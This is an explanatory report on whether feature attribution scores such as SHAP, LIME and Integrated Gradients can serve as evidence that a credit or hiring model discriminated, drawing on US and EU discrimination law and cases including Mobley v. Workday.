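# Feature attribution as legal evidence that a model discriminated

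## What attribution scores measure and what discrimination claims allege

Feature attribution methods take one output of a predictive model, such as a credit score, and divide it among the facts that went into it, giving each fact a number called its attribution score. Developers mostly use these scores to find faults in their models, but an expert witness can use them too. Suppose a bank refuses a loan, the applicant sues for discrimination, and an expert examines the bank's model and reports that it gave weight to the applicant's race, with a figure for how much. Whether that figure helps the applicant depends on how the expert computed it and on what kind of discrimination the applicant alleges.

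### The lender's model

A trained model is a formula that software has fitted to past cases. A lender supplies records of old loans, and the software adjusts the formula until its output matches, as closely as possible, which borrowers repaid. Each piece of information the formula takes in, such as debt, income or years at an address, is an input feature. The output is a score, which in lending usually represents risk. To turn scores into decisions, someone must set a decision threshold, the level at which the lender refuses a loan. This is a business choice made by the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make or support decisions, even if another company built the model.

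A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. A protected group is a group whose members share such an attribute. A hypothetical lender's scorecard gives applicants 50 risk points for high debt, 45 for a missed payment and 10 for belonging to a protected group. The lender refuses anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant who belongs to the group and has high debt but no missed payments scores 60 points and is refused.

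Anyone can read the 10 off this card, but many credit models don't list a feature's effect this way. In a gradient-boosted model, hundreds of small decision trees each add a little to the score, and the same feature may raise one applicant's risk and lower another's. Attribution methods are meant to recover a number like the 10 from such models.

### Dividing the points

The best-known rule for the division comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split a payout among players who had earned it together, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko suggested using it in machine learning in 2011, according to the textbook chapter *SHAP*. It became popular after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) connected it to several competing methods and named it SHAP, a name that now covers a family of software.

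The calculation starts from a reference person or population, the baseline. It switches the baseline's features to the applicant's values one at a time and records how far each switch moves the output. Because the effect of a switch can depend on which switches came before it, the rule averages over every possible order. The result for feature *i* is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

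Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ is any subset without feature $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's output for a person with the applicant's values on the features in $S$ and the baseline's values on the rest, so the bracket is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

The baseline is a person outside the group with low debt and no missed payment, who scores 0. For the refused applicant, the sum for group membership has four terms.

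| Features already switched | Points before | Points after adding group | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/3 |
| Debt | 50 | 60 | 10 | 1/6 |
| Payment record | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/6 |
| Debt and payment record | 50 | 60 | 10 | 1/3 |

Switching the payment record changes nothing, since neither the applicant nor the baseline person has missed a payment. The weighted sum for group is 10. The same steps give 50 for debt and 0 for the payment record, so the three scores add up to 60, the full difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also give a shortcut for models that add weighted features, assuming the features are independent. Each feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Using the baseline's zeros instead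 of the averages gives 50 × (1 − 0) = 50 for debt and 10 × (1 − 0) = 10 for group, matching the longer calculation.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives the usual reading of attribution scores. A score's size reflects how much a feature influences the prediction, its sign shows the direction, and a high value on age or race "may raise ethical or legal concerns". That is a fair description of the 10, provided readers know what quantity it measures.

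Group membership's attribution score is 10 of the risk points. The same formula can also divide the refusal itself among the features, with $v(S)$ equal to 1 where the lender refuses and 0 where it approves. Debt alone brings the total to 50, which is enough for refusal, so it adds 1 in every order. Group membership adds nothing in any order, so its score for the decision is 0, even though the applicant and model are the same. If an expert reports "the score for race" without naming the output, opposing counsel should ask which output it describes.

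The Shapley value, which counsel may also hear described as the unique correct division, is unique only once a rule for replacing "missing" features has been fixed. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express the output as a sum of feature shares, only the Shapley value combines local accuracy with two further properties: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature cannot lose credit when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. Their proof takes the replacement rule as given, and the choice of baseline is part of that rule. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which uses the method to pick the reasons a lender gives for a refusal, compares the applicant with people who passed. It claims only that the shares add up to an account of that particular comparison. A different set of reference people can produce different shares.

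### LIME and Integrated Gradients

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs each through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real applicant most heavily. The weights in that sum are the attribution scores. For the lender's card, the sum matches the model exactly and the weights are the card's points. For a complicated model, the sum is an approximation that holds only near one person. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly nonlinear even in that range, there may be no faithful simple approximation. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME, with its usual settings, can violate local accuracy, so the scores need not sum to the model's output.

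Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline, but it has no switching of features one by one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the applicant $x$ and move every feature along it at once, adding up how sensitive the output $F$ is to feature $i$ on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

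These scores also sum to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline. The method suits neural networks, whose output changes smoothly enough to have a gradient almost everywhere. A tree model's output changes in jumps, which is one reason credit experts more often use SHAP.

All three methods return 50 and 10 for the lender's points, but their scores can differ when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the model's output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the person has 1 on the first input and 3 on the second. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the person's values. The Shapley value attributes half to each, because it averages over the two orders in which the inputs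 can be changed from the baseline, and the output rises only when the second change is made. They write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". If the second input were race, one competent expert would attribute half the output to race and another would attribute none, and neither would have made a mistake.

### One applicant or all of them

Each number so far describes one person's result. Experts also report a global score, which shows how much a feature matters to the model across many people. The common recipe, as the chapter *SHAP* describes it, is to compute the attribution score for every person in the data, drop the minus signs and take the mean:

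$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl|\phi_j^{(k)}\bigr|$$

where $m$ is the number of people and $\phi_j^{(k)}$ is the score of feature $j$ for person $k$.

Suppose one in five of the lender's applicants belongs to the protected group. Measured against the same baseline, every member scores 10 on group and everyone else scores 0, so the global figure is 2. On a bar chart beside debt, a 2 may look negligible, even though the lender added 10 points to every member. Because the global figure drops the signs, a scorecard that took 10 points off each member would also yield 2, so the figure doesn't show who gained.

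Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a lot overall but very little in a particular case, or the reverse. An applicant challenging a particular refusal therefore needs the score for that refusal, while someone challenging a lender's whole practice needs scores from across its applicants, with positive and negative signs preserved and each group reported separately.

### What the law treats as discrimination

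American law forbids discrimination sector by sector. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* lists the main federal statutes, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for employment, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 for housing and its financing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) for creditors. Claims under these statutes rely on two theories of liability, though not every statute clearly supports both.

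Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A guide from the Stanford AI Lab, based on government manuals and written mainly about employment, describes how claimants usually prove it. The claimant first makes a prima facie case, which is enough proof to require an answer. The employer then offers another explanation, and the claimant tries to show that it is a pretext. The burden of persuading the court stays with the claimant throughout. The initial proof can be a comparison with a similarly placed person, statistics, or direct evidence of motive, and a court may infer motive from the difference in treatment. An attribution score fits most naturally here, as evidence that a protected attribute entered into the decision. It would rarely be enough alone, because statistics by themselves do not normally prove an individual's case, according to the Stanford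 guide, and because a score describes a formula rather than the conduct of the employer or lender that the claim is about.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of motive. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes disparate impact as liability for policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The claimant begins with a gap in outcomes, which an attribution score does not measure. An expert would find the gap at the scorecard lender by counting refusals inside and outside the group. Attribution may then help identify which feature produces the gap. Under Title VII, the employer must then justify the practice, and a claimant who loses that argument can still win by proving there was a less discriminatory alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out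 that this burden is awkward because the claimant generally has less money, less expertise and less knowledge of the model than the company.

For credit, disparate-impact theory itself is now in dispute. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had included language on an "effects test" since 1977, according to the consumer-law group NCLC. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed that language, effective 21 July, on the view that ECOA never covered unintended effects. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in a note to clients, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, that it is unclear whether courts will agree. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on 29 October to stop the changes, Rouzer reports. NCLC and the Legal Defense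 Fund represent them. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

According to the CFPB, as summarised by KPMG (2026), the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws are unchanged, so a refused mortgage applicant has options that a refused credit-card applicant may lack. ECOA's ban on disparate treatment also remains in force. More credit claimants will probably have to show that a lender used the protected attribute or a proxy for it, and they will want attribution evidence to do so.

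European law makes a similar distinction but allocates the burden differently. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises direct discrimination as discrimination on the basis of a protected ground such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. The user of such a rule has a defence if it "is objectively justified by a legitimate aim" and the means are appropriate and necessary, according to EU law quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 uses the same two categories.

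Neither European category requires proof of intent to discriminate, which is the main difference from American disparate treatment. Once the claimant has made a prima facie case, the burden of proof moves to the defendant. Making the prima facie case is the hard part. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* observes that indirect discrimination can stay hidden, since a refused applicant sees only one decision and not the wider pattern. An attribution score may be worth more to a European claimant than to an American one because it only has to raise an inference that the defendant must then dispel.

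### Use, effect and responsibility

The Finnish credit company Svea Ekonomi used a scoring system much like the invented card. It gave men fewer creditworthiness points than women, because men default more often, and gave native Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that one refused applicant would have met the company's criteria had he been a woman or spoken Swedish. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once and set a conditional fine of €100,000, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

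That case involved three separate findings. The points table showed that the system used sex and language. Rescoring the man as a woman, or as a Swedish speaker, showed that using those traits changed his result. The tribunal then held the company legally responsible. Nobody needed an attribution method because the points were open to inspection. With an opaque model, an expert may present one number as if it settled all three matters, although its relevance to each is different.

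An attribution score is relevant evidence of whether the model used the attribute, but it can mislead in both directions. Some versions of SHAP fill in missing features based on how features go together in the data. As the chapter *SHAP* explains, a feature that the model ignores can then receive a nonzero score merely because it correlates with one that the model uses. A feature that the model does use can also receive a score of zero. Suppose the lender rewrote its card so that group membership subtracted 10 points for people with a clean payment record and added 10 for people with a missed payment. A member with low debt and one missed payment would have 45 + 10 = 55 points and be refused. Switching group membership before the missed payment moves the total from 0 to −10, and switching it afterward moves the total from 45 to 55. The average is exactly 0, even though group membership caused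 the refusal.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general form of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For reasonably flexible models, someone with only the SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature. The proof concerns features with a range of values, such as age, more than yes-or-no features. It does not apply to models that only add weighted features, which is why the 10 on the original card can be taken at face value. They recommend running the model again with the feature changed.

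Few lenders would openly put race into a model, so the harder disputes over whether a model uses a protected attribute involve proxies, which are unprotected inputs that carry information about it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) constructs a model that ignores the protected attribute but relies on another input from which it can be calculated. The attribute's Shapley value is zero for everyone, yet the model's outputs still differ with the attribute. That zero is therefore very weak evidence for a defendant claiming equal treatment.

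Whether the model's use of group membership changed the decision depends on the threshold. The applicant with high debt had 60 points and would have had 50 without the 10 for group membership, which still means refusal. If the applicant had a missed payment instead of high debt, the attribution score for group membership would again be 10, but removing it would lower the total from 55 to 45, and the lender would approve the application. The attribution score alone therefore doesn't show whether group membership changed the decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found the same problem in an audit of hiring software, where the size of the raw attribution scores failed to identify the decisions that had been changed. It instead altered the protected inputs and observed the result. A flip test does this for the protected attribute alone.

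SHAP scores and causal estimates can also differ for a whole market. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trained a model on real mortgage records to predict which applications lenders had denied. SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points of the denial rate to race. A causal analysis of the same records estimated that race had a direct effect of 1.9 points and an indirect effect of 6.1 points through factors such as debt and credit score. The causal estimates depend on assumptions about which factors influence which, and the SHAP figure describes a stand-in model that the researchers built, so neither shows a court what happened to a particular borrower.

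Attribution scores alone do not establish legal responsibility. A statute must cover the defendant and the kind of decision, and the defendant must have no good defence. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* gives the example of ride-hailing platforms, which have been able to escape Title VII even though they dismiss drivers based on passenger ratings that may be discriminatory. Even if an expert proved that race affected those ratings, the driver would still have no Title VII claim. Svea Ekonomi, by contrast, had a statistical reason for every point it deducted, but the tribunal objected to that very use of statistics. In April 2026, Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), reported that some credit institutions had never checked whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation.

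## What a claimant must prove in the United States

A claimant who alleges disparate treatment must prove causation and purpose. The protected attribute must have caused the decision, to whatever degree the statute requires, and a person or company that the statute covers must have acted because of that attribute. An attribution score is evidence about causation. It is good evidence of purpose mainly when the protected attribute is an input to the model. In the leading American lawsuit over hiring software, the maker denies that its tools use protected attributes.

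### How much causation each statute requires

Title VII, the federal employment statute, requires claimants to prove the least. Congress amended it in 1991 so that a claimant can win by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. Under the same amendment, if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop and award legal fees. It cannot award damages or order the employer to hire the claimant.

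Suppose an employer screened job applicants with the hypothetical lender's scorecard, and the 10 points were for race. For the applicant with high debt, the attribution score of 10 supports a finding that race was a motivating factor, but the employer can avoid damages by rescoring the applicant without the 10 points to show that they would still fail. The applicant with a missed payment would pass without the 10 points and can seek the full remedy.

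Workers aged 40 and over who sue under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) must prove more than Title VII claimants do. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that age must be a but-for cause, a factor without which the employer would not have made the decision. The Court noted that Congress had added the motivating-factor language to Title VII but not to the ADEA. The burden of persuasion never shifts to the employer, so a claimant loses if they prove only that age played some part in the decision.

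*University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) applied the same standard to retaliation under Title VII, where an employer punishes someone for complaining about discrimination. *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) applied it to section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and bars race discrimination in making contracts, including loans. Under *Comcast*, even the complaint must allege facts that make but-for causation plausible. Claimants usually file the complaint before they have seen the model, so they tend not to have an attribution score to support it.

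A claimant can prove but-for cause without showing that the protected trait was the only cause. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination, describes the test as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. An event can have several but-for causes, as when a collision happens both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn, the opinion's own example. An employer therefore can't disprove but-for cause by pointing to the missed payment if the applicant would have passed without the points for race. On this account, the flip test closely resembles the legal test, and an attribution score is a less direct substitute.

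| Claim | Causation the claimant must prove | What an attribution score can support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII disparate treatment | Motivating factor | The attribute contributed to the output the employer used | Purpose, and an answer to the same-decision defence |
| Title VII retaliation | But-for cause | Little, unless the model takes in a worker's complaint history | Proof that the decision would have been different |
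| ADEA disparate treatment | But-for cause | Age contributed to the output | The same proof, and purpose |
| Section 1981 | But-for cause | Race contributed to the output | The same proof, and purpose |
| Disparate impact | A specific practice caused a gap between groups | Which input or tool produces the gap | The gap itself, and an answer to the employer's justification |

Neither the Fair Housing Act nor ECOA contains Title VII's motivating-factor clause. *Comcast* treated but-for cause as the ordinary rule unless Congress provides otherwise, so lenders will probably argue that credit claimants must prove it, and a careful claimant will prepare to do so.

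### Purpose, and rules that name the attribute

Causation isn't enough, because a neutral rule can also severely harm one group. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) is the usual authority on this point. Massachusetts gave veterans absolute preference for civil-service jobs when more than 98 per cent of its veterans were men, and legislators must have known that women would lose out. The Supreme Court still found no discriminatory purpose, which would have required the state to choose the policy at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts use much the same idea under the discrimination statutes.

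The inquiry changes when a rule names the protected attribute. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made female employees pay about 15 per cent more into the pension fund than men on the same salary, because women on average live longer. The mortality figures were correct, but the Court found discrimination, asking whether the department would have treated a woman differently but for her sex. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs with lead exposure to protect any children they might have. The Court held that the absence of a malevolent motive did not make an explicitly sex-based policy neutral.

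These two cases give attribution evidence its strongest legal basis. If sex is an input and the output changes with it, the deployer's formula treats otherwise identical people differently because of sex. Statistical accuracy is not a defence, and the Finnish tribunal also rejected that argument from Svea Ekonomi. The deployer is left with the statutory defences, which are narrow. Title VII lets an employer rely on sex, religion or national origin where it is a genuine occupational qualification, but has no such exception for race.

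Regulation B lets a lender use age in a statistically sound credit scoring system as long as the system does not count age against applicants aged 62 or over. A nonzero attribution score for age therefore does not prove a violation by itself. An expert would need to report whether the score is positive or negative for those applicants, which the usual global bar chart does not show.

People wrote the rules challenged in *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls*. In a trained model, software sets the weights, so a defendant may argue that nobody decided to penalise women. The claimant's best reply is that somebody chose to supply sex as an input and somebody else chose to act on the result. That reply fails if the developer used data on sex only to test the finished model for disparities, so the expert should establish whether the deployed model takes sex as an input.

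In its first lawsuit over AI hiring, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, alleged that a tutoring company called iTutorGroup had set an explicit rule in its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the complaint, one rejected applicant applied again with a later birth date but otherwise identical details, and got an interview. This was a flip test done without access to the software. The company settled, as Creel and Rynarzewska note in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*.

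### Whose purpose counts when a model decides

Because a model has no purposes, the claimant has to look for the purposes of the people behind it. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" when applied to building or deploying an AI system, because complex systems are hard to explain in a way that would reveal what a human wanted. They imagine a lender whose model has no race input but learns that customers of certain shops and banks, or residents of certain census tracts, default more often. Those facts predict default partly because they carry information about race. Nobody at the lender considered race, and the model did what the lender built it to do.

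A disparate treatment claim against that lender would fail even if census tract had a large attribution score. Banks and colleagues also doubt that a court would treat the model as classifying people by race, because the Supreme Court has defined racial classification in formal terms. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), for example, it accepted a prosecutor's reason for striking Latino jurors as race-neutral, even though the reason was likely to exclude many Latinos. Their pessimism seems justified for models like this one, but it applies much less to a model that has race as an input, because *Manhart* makes it largely unnecessary to look for hidden motives.

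*Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about an army reservist, held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor steers an unbiased official into dismissing someone. A developer who deliberately built a preference into a screening tool would be steering the hiring manager in a similar way. The comparison requires a biased person, though, and there may not be one if the model picked up a pattern from old hiring records.

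A claimant with no direct evidence of motive can attack the employer's explanation. Creel and Rynarzewska write that when software did the screening, the standard explanation is that the employer relied on the tool in good faith and had no reason to suspect it. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), jurors who disbelieve an employer's stated reason may infer intentional discrimination from their disbelief together with the prima facie case. Attribution evidence could help discredit that reason. If a manager testifies that the tool compared only skills and an expert shows that graduation year affected the score, jurors can understand why the testimony is wrong. But the manager may have believed the vendor, and several federal appeals courts protect employers who acted on an honest mistake.

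In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon in New York rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for cancelling humanities grants on the basis of viewpoint. Creel and Rynarzewska acknowledge that this was a constitutional case but expect employers to try the same defence.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* has tested these questions further than any other American case. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, rather than the employers that used its recruitment software, in federal court in San Francisco. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and that every one had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied.

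Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. She ruled on the amended complaint in July 2024, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Workday argued that the statutes did not cover software vendors. Judge Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates for employers, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent. Title VII, the ADEA and the disability statute all define "employer" to include an agent, and the complaint plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

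At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an intentional discrimination claim could succeed only if an employer knew. Judge Lin concluded that, without agent liability, it appeared nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation. Under her reasoning, the vendor's purpose can therefore count, provided the employer has delegated a hiring function to it.

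The disparate impact claims went forward because Mobley had identified a practice (screening with Workday's algorithms), and more than 100 rejections across many industries suggested that a common component disadvantaged people like him. Some rejections arrived at hours that suggested software had made them.

Mobley's claims of intentional race and age discrimination failed because the complaint lacked specific facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Judge Lin accepted that the tools could plausibly detect that he was Black and over 40, since his applications showed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a graduation year of 1995. Mobley argued that the company knew about the effects, but Judge Lin held that awareness of adverse consequences is insufficient, citing Ninth Circuit precedent consistent with *Feeney*. Roderick Cooks, one of Mobley's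 lawyers, said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* (2025) that the court found no particular decision-maker could be identified. The written ruling does not make that broader finding, and it allows Mobley to ask to restore the claims if discovery turns up evidence of intent.

Attribution scores would not have saved those claims. An expert might have used them to show that Mobley's graduation year or the name of his college lowered his results. That would have strengthened the allegation that the tools detected his age and race, but Judge Lin had already accepted that allegation as plausible. To fill the gap she identified, he would have needed facts about what people intended, such as a design document stating an aim to favour recent graduates.

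In May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 to be notified of the age claim so that they could opt in. Judge Lin found that the central issue was whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older applicants, and that the whole group could try to prove this with common evidence. She reasoned that although employers might weigh the recommendations differently, the applicants had all allegedly competed on unequal footing. The standard at this stage is close to plausibility, and she made no finding on whether the system discriminated.

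In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, Strydom (2026) notes that that ruling limits the collective to people whose applications went through Workday's AI because an employer had switched it on. The collective excludes anyone an employer rejected using criteria the employer had chosen itself. An expert using feature attribution would therefore have to separate the contribution of Workday's model from that of each employer's settings before either party could be held responsible for its part.

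In March 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. Workday relied on failed attempts in Congress to amend the statute and on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of the law. In the same ruling, Lin dismissed claims under California's employment statute because the complaint didn't tie them to California. She also dismissed one applicant's disability claim. The applicant had cancer and asthma, and nothing in the complaint indicated that a screening tool could detect either, as the employment lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs had until 27 March to amend the complaint.

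The plaintiffs filled both gaps. On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also let the disability claim proceed on new allegations that hiring tools infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. She decided only that the plaintiffs had permission to add those allegations, so the ruling doesn't establish that the tools infer anything. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add it. Workday responded that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports.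 An attribution analysis of the deployed tools could test whether they look only at job qualifications. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal the ADEA question to the Ninth Circuit early, according to Law360's case page *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In its most recent filings, Workday attacks the plaintiffs' evidence. On 10 November 2026 it opposed their request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says the plaintiffs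 describe the same silence and rejection from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

That comparison would be important if it were sound, because equal rejection rates with and without the tool would suggest that the tool was not the cause. But Workday describes a set of applicants' declarations, which can't show how often comparable people succeeded at either kind of employer. The missing ages are a more basic problem for the plaintiffs, because an expert without that data cannot measure the gap on which the age claim depends, however good the attribution analysis is. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the remaining claims are disparate impact claims, which the federal government now opposes.

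### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", to reconsider pending cases and settlements that rely on it, and to explore whether federal law can override state disparate impact laws. Creel and Rynarzewska stress that an executive order cannot take away private claims under Title VII, the ADEA or the disability statute. But it removes the government as an ally for claimants. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting part of Mobley's case in April 2024.

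In December 2025, the Justice Department finalised a rule rescinding the disparate impact provision of its regulations under Title VI, the statute on discrimination by recipients of federal money. Private claimants have not been able to bring disparate impact claims under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so only agencies could. Someone who suspects that a federally funded university's admissions model disadvantages Black applicants must now prove intent or rely on another law.

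The CFPB removed the effects test for credit discrimination from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, because of how ECOA is worded. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that the Supreme Court found disparate impact liability in housing and age discrimination law because those statutes contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA instead forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, which the CFPB reads as referring to the lender's intent. NCLC, which opposes the rule, replies that Congress expressly modelled ECOA on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the decision that created disparate impact liability in employment.

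Courts will ultimately decide whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, because under *Loper Bright* they owe no deference to the CFPB's reading of the statute. According to Husch Blackwell, no federal appeals court has definitively ruled out such claims or confirmed them for all purposes in a clear modern decision. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the CFPB's rule, in a separate case from the one the National Urban League filed in October.

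Under the new commentary to Regulation B, a lender still violates ECOA if neutral criteria serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender "designed or applied" them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis. Attribution evidence can help show that an input works as a proxy and that it affected the outcome, but intention needs other proof. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) describes the evidence required as emails and other documents showing intentional bias.

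The word "applied" may lead to litigation. Suppose a lender's analysts report that the model penalises applicants through an input that closely tracks race, and the lender keeps using it. Shelby Leighton, a lawyer who represents discrimination plaintiffs, told Bloomberg Government that continuing to use software known to exclude Black people begins to look like a wish to exclude them. But *Feeney* and the *Mobley* ruling both hold that knowledge alone does not establish purpose. The report would be stronger evidence if the lender had also rejected an equally accurate model without the problem, because it would then be harder to believe that the lender kept its model merely "in spite of" the effect on Black applicants.

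The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, then issued two opinions in June 2026. One concluded that ECOA creates no disparate impact liability. The other declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines under Title VII unconstitutional because they pressure employers into making decisions based on race. It would treat disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent and limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The opinions do not bind courts, but if judges adopted that view, a claimant would have to connect a statistical gap to probable intent, and evidence of which inputs produced the gap would become more important.

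### What survives, and the risk in correcting a model

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so neither the President nor the Office of Legal Counsel can repeal it. The Fair Housing Act's version rests on the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject. *Inclusive Communities* requires claimants to trace a disparity to a specific policy. Attribution is suited to this task when the policy is a model with dozens of inputs.

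State law varies more. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes against credit discrimination, and Maryland added protection against housing policies with discriminatory effects in May 2026. The new Regulation B should carry little weight when a state court interprets its own state's statute. Someone refused a credit card in one of these states may therefore have an effects claim that they might not have elsewhere.

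Banks and colleagues think the Supreme Court is the greater long-term threat to disparate impact law. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act's effects test and shifted the focus to evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. The decision does not change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, but its reasoning could extend to them. Justice Scalia raised the constitutional objection to disparate impact law in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), writing that it often requires employers to make decisions because of racial outcomes.

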